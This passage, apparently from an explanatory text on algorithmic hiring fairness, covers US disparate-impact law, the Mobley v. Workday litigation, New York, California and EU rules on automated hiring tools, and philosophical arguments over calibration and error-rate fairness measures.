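The four-fifths guideline is advice about which gaps deserve attention, and an employer doesn't break the law merely by falling below 0.8. The law itself, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. It also forbids *disparate impact*, which means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group without good reason. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991.

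*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the steps of a disparate-impact case. The plaintiff points to a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by naming an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would meet the employer's needs without the significant effect.

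If the awards in the award pool were jobs, a plaintiff would easily get past the first step, because the impact ratio is 0.76 and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The employer would then have to show that its scores identify people who can do the job, which requires evidence about true outcomes. A perfect model would have a lower impact ratio in this pool, 0.6, but its owner would have a strong defense. At the last step, the plaintiff could still win by showing that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap was available.

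A good overall ratio isn't a complete defense either. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates, and argued that this final result answered the complaint. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Title VII protects the individuals who failed the test as well as the group. An employer that shortlists with a model therefore has to check the shortlist as well as its final hires.

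### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) ordered its staff to close every investigation based on disparate impact, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. One of these investigations concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, who said that delivery quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and so hurt women more than men. She sued the EEOC, but a judge ruled that she had no standing to challenge its decision. He suggested she could sue Amazon directly.

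In an opinion on June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, calling the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and press employers to make decisions based on race. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would limit disparate impact liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Employers would need to show only that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap.

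Other agencies took the same position. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August. The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected that it would issue a final rule rescinding the guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The proposal was at the White House for review by October, but the EEOC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

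These steps change who brings cases more than they change the law. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and courts don't have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel. Applicants can still sue under Title VII and state law. If courts adopted the office's reading, impact ratios would carry less weight, and evidence that a person's stated group changed the decision would carry more. A matched set provides that kind of evidence about a model, although a court might still ask what the employer knew or intended.

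### The Workday case

Mobley v. Workday is the best-known test of how these rules apply to AI screening. Workday sells recruitment software, and Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says its tools led to his rejection from more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an employer's agent when the employer delegates part of its hiring to the software (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to sue together. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims.

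On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that claims under California's employment discrimination law could proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. According to MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026), the ruling covers even applicants outside the state. Workday can be directly liable for its own part in a hiring decision, whether or not its customer is liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the tools can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. The plaintiffs still have to prove the remaining claims, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

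The plaintiffs don't yet have the counts they need to calculate an impact ratio by age. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also found that Workday doesn't control its customers' applicant data. She ordered Workday to hand over reports on the makeup of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools, but such reports count employees, not rejected applicants. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reports that the EEOC is now trying to abolish the annual version of these reports.

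On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the company's arguments. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contain no ages, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or no response, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

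That last comparison is weak evidence. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look alike at both kinds of employer even if the features changed many other applicants' results. Comparing the same employers' selection rates by age before and after they switched a feature on would be much more informative.

Workday also argues that a court would have to examine its role job by job because recruiters at each employer make the decisions. This dispute affects measurement too, because many single jobs have too few applicants to show a significant gap, while pooling jobs can hide gaps or create them. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

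### Rules that encourage or require testing

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The audit does not cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone suing under another law.

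For tools that produce scores, the city's rules use a *scoring rate*, the share of a group whose scores are above the median of the whole sample. The rate uses this threshold even if the employer uses a different one. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves half a standard deviation apart, as in the earlier threshold example. About 60% of A and 40% of B score above the median, so the published ratio is 0.67. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.35.

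Tied scores can also change the result. In the award pool, the median of all 2,000 probabilities is 20%, the probability given to 500 people in A. Counting only people above the median gives rates of 50% and 38%, and a ratio of 0.76. Including people at the median, as Anzenberg and colleagues did in their comparison of hiring models, raises A's rate to 100% and lowers the ratio to 0.38. A language model that rates every applicant from 1 to 5 will produce many such ties.

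The maximum penalty under the New York law is $1,500 a day per violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). A state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective.

California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. They don't specify a measure of unfairness or a passing score, but courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer may therefore have to choose between using its tests as a defense and keeping them privileged, as Workday has done.

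The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Employers must assign trained people to oversee the system and tell workers that it is in use. The Act doesn't prescribe a group measure, but calculating any of these measures requires knowing each person's group, and the Act lets providers process sensitive data such as race, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. The duties for hiring systems were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

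### Why lowering one group's threshold may be illegal

An employer with an impact ratio of 0.76 could raise it by lowering the threshold for group B. In the award pool, B needs 20 more yeses to reach 0.8. B's next people in line each have a 10% chance of being qualified, while 500 rejected people in A each have a 20% chance. The employer would pass over better candidates because of their group, which is disparate treatment.

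In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Courts have yet to settle how far this ban applies to AI screening, but a score that decides which applicants advance looks very much like a test.

Throwing out a test's results because of a racial gap can be illegal. New Haven discarded the results of its promotion exams for firefighters because Black and Hispanic candidates had passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates, far below the four-fifths guideline. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the candidates who did well. An employer that discards results because of such a gap needs strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and the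 gap alone isn't enough.

Employers have safer options. They can drop a requirement that the job doesn't need, or choose, from several equally accurate models, the one with the smallest gap between groups, and then apply one threshold to everybody. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that some uses of race in building a model are lawful too, such as learning which other facts predict well for each group. Current federal agencies would probably resist this. In June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, so employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on them in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026).

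### Are equal error rates a requirement of fairness?

The law leaves the COMPAS question open, since ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about error rates and calibration, not selection rates. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. He imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organizers know only each person's stride length, which predicts height equally well for men and women, so they exclude everyone whose stride is above a single limit. In his illustration, the limit excludes 40 of the 80 men who are short enough (50%) and 20 of the 100 women (20%). To equalize these rates, the organizers would have to exclude some women while accepting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

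Long argues that a fair procedure gives proper weight to each person's interest in avoiding a mistaken decision, and that the threshold reflects that weight. He also describes a case in which officials give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalizing false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black defendants, making it harder for them to get the money. He concludes that unequal false positive rates don't show that COMPAS was unfair, but he doesn't conclude that it was fair.

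Long overstates the arithmetic when he writes that, with calibrated scores and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate will have the higher false positive rate. This is true for many ordinary score distributions, including the stride example, but not all. In the award pool, calibrated probabilities give equal false positive rates at a threshold of 50%. The error doesn't undermine his moral argument, which needs only some cases in which equal false positive rates would require unequal thresholds.

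Hellman defends comparing errors because, in her view, fairness concerns how a judge treats people, while calibration concerns what the judge should believe about a defendant. She focuses on the number of false positives for each false negative, because it can reflect the weight given to harming innocent people relative to missing offenders. In the COMPAS counts, this ratio was 1.5 for black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants. The system seems to have accepted about twice as much harm to innocent black defendants as to innocent white defendants for the same benefit.

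That inference can fail. Treatment equality compares the same two kinds of error, and the award pool fails it only because the groups' base rates differ, even though both groups have the same threshold and error rates. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a sign of unfairness, not proof, so her view is compatible with Long's claim that equal error rates aren't a necessary condition. An auditor who finds an unequal ratio has reason to check whether the thresholds, the recorded outcomes or the data on one group are at fault.

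#### The coin example

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries the measures on a case in which nobody seems to have a complaint. Each person has a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and people go at random to one of two rooms. An assessor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Here is a version with 20 people in each room, assuming that the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict:

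| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions of heads (selection rate) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |

The assessor knows every coin's exact chance and ignores the rooms. The rooms have equal base rates, but they still differ in selection rate, both error rates and predictive value. Of the usual criteria, only calibration within groups holds. Hedden concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness.

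Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply to Hedden in *People are not coins*. A coin's label describes that coin, but a model uses data on other people who seem similar to make a prediction about an applicant. Its errors therefore depend on whose records the developer collected and which facts those records contain. If a model works badly for a minority because the developer has little data on them, the minority can reasonably complain about its error rates. This argument shows that Hedden's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to people, but it doesn't show that fairness always requires equal error rates.

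Benjamin Eva's *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022) proposes another condition, that the gap between two groups' average scores should match the gap between their base rates. The coins meet it because the average label is 50% in both rooms. Any model that is calibrated within groups also meets it. If the base rates were 50% for group A and 30% for group B, a model that gave them average scores of 60% and 30% would fail, because the gap between its scores would be 30 points instead of 20. The condition's weakness is that it only constrains averages. A model could give B's unqualified applicants higher scores than its qualified ones and still pass, as long as the gap between the two groups' averages was 20 points.

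Calibration isn't enough for fairness, as the bank that scored people only by postcode showed. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that it isn't always necessary either. They use the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of wrongful discrimination. Roughly, it means treating people worse because they belong to a socially significant group, when such acts either are common enough to leave the group worse off or come from hostility or a belief that the group is inferior. Loi and Heitz consider a lack of calibration unfair when a recommendation system's scores mean different things for two groups, because one group can expect worse results from using them. But they see no discrimination when a decision-maker uses uncalibrated scores in a way that gives both groups equal error rates and leaves neither worse off.

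### When should a base rate count as a fact?

Calibration, error rates and base rate tracking all take the recorded outcomes as given. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) contrasts two assumptions about such records. One is that they show people's real abilities, and the other is that the groups are in fact equal and any recorded difference comes from faulty measurement.

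The choice of assumption can reverse the conclusion about whether a model is fair. Under the second assumption, some of the B applicants recorded as unqualified are in fact qualified, so the award model's equal true positive rates may hide a gap, as described earlier. Only evidence from outside the records can show which assumption is closer to the truth. For example, an employer could compare managers' ratings with grades from people who didn't know whose work they were grading, and a court could compare arrests with surveys of crime victims.

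A base rate can also be accurate and still result from injustice. If group B had worse schools, fewer of its members may have the skills a job requires. Hiring someone who can't do the job doesn't repair the schooling, and if the job is surgery, it harms patients. But in earlier work Hellman argued that people have a duty not to compound an injustice. One of her examples is insurance for women whose partners have beaten them. An insurer may be right that these women are more likely to be hurt again, but charging them more adds a financial loss to the original wrong.

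How much weight an unjust base rate deserves depends partly on what a yes does for the person who gets it. If the award in the example paid for training, group B's 30% base rate would be a reason to give the group more awards, since the training could supply the missing skills. If the award were a loan, the same base rate would be a weaker reason to give more, because people who couldn't repay would end up worse off, as in the simulations by Liu and colleagues.

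### Models that favor a disadvantaged group

American legal scholars distinguish two aims of discrimination law. *Anticlassification* means nobody should treat individuals differently because of their group. *Antisubordination* means the law should end the inferior position of groups such as Black Americans, and this aim may permit different treatment. A matched set tests for different treatment of individuals, while selection rates in a real pool show more about the position of groups.

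The two aims lead to different judgments of the newer models that favor Black-coded or female names on otherwise equal files. Under the first aim, the preference is wrong whichever group it favors. Title VII largely follows this view. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the statute protects white workers too, and in June 2025, in Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services, that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to bring a claim.

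Antisubordination offers a possible defense of these models, but not a strong one. Nobody chose the preference as a remedy or matched its size to a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues found a preference for Black-coded names of at most 3 points, whereas Bommasani and colleagues found an average shortfall of about 29 points at the positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. A model that responds to names also helps people with distinctive names, who haven't necessarily suffered the most discrimination. The preference also doesn't resemble the affirmative action that the Supreme Court upheld in 1979 and 1987, when employers had adopted deliberate, temporary plans to correct a clear imbalance in their workforces.

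Under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, an employer whose model marks down White men's names treats those men worse because of their group. But without hostility, this counts as wrongful discrimination only if such acts are common enough to leave White men worse off relative to others. One employer's 2-point gap would hardly do that, though the combined decisions of thousands of employers using the same model might.

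### Which measures people prefer

Surveys haven't found one measure that people prefer in every setting. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) had people choose between imaginary models that predicted crime or skin cancer. Demographic parity matched their choices best. In *An empirical study on the perceived fairness of realistic, imperfect machine learning models*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 500 people on bail decisions. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but they were far from unanimous. The results may differ largely because the studies offered different choices. Neither result shows which measure is morally right, since a majority can prefer a measure without having thought about thresholds or base rates.

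### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

All these measures need a particular pool of people and a particular decision. Anthis and colleagues argue that, therefore, nobody can guarantee group fairness for a general-purpose language model. The same model may screen nurses in one country and loan applicants in another, where different groups matter. Its developer can't list every use in advance.

The arithmetic supports them. The lenient setting for group B described earlier equalizes selection rates in the award pool. In a pool where B's base rate was 50%, like A's, the same setting would select 61% of B and 50% of A. No fixed set of error rates gives equal selection rates in both pools unless the model is no better than chance at identifying B's qualified people.

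But an employer that uses the model for one job has a definite applicant pool, prompt and threshold, and can count the decisions. Its audit covers only that use. The EU's AI Act reflects this division by basing its hiring duties on what a system is for. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool takes on the provider's duties.

Deciding what counts as one use can be difficult. Workday says two companies built the three features in its case, using different training data, and that each customer configures them. An audit of all three together could mix very different decisions. Auditing each customer's setup separately avoids this, but leaves fewer applicants in each test.
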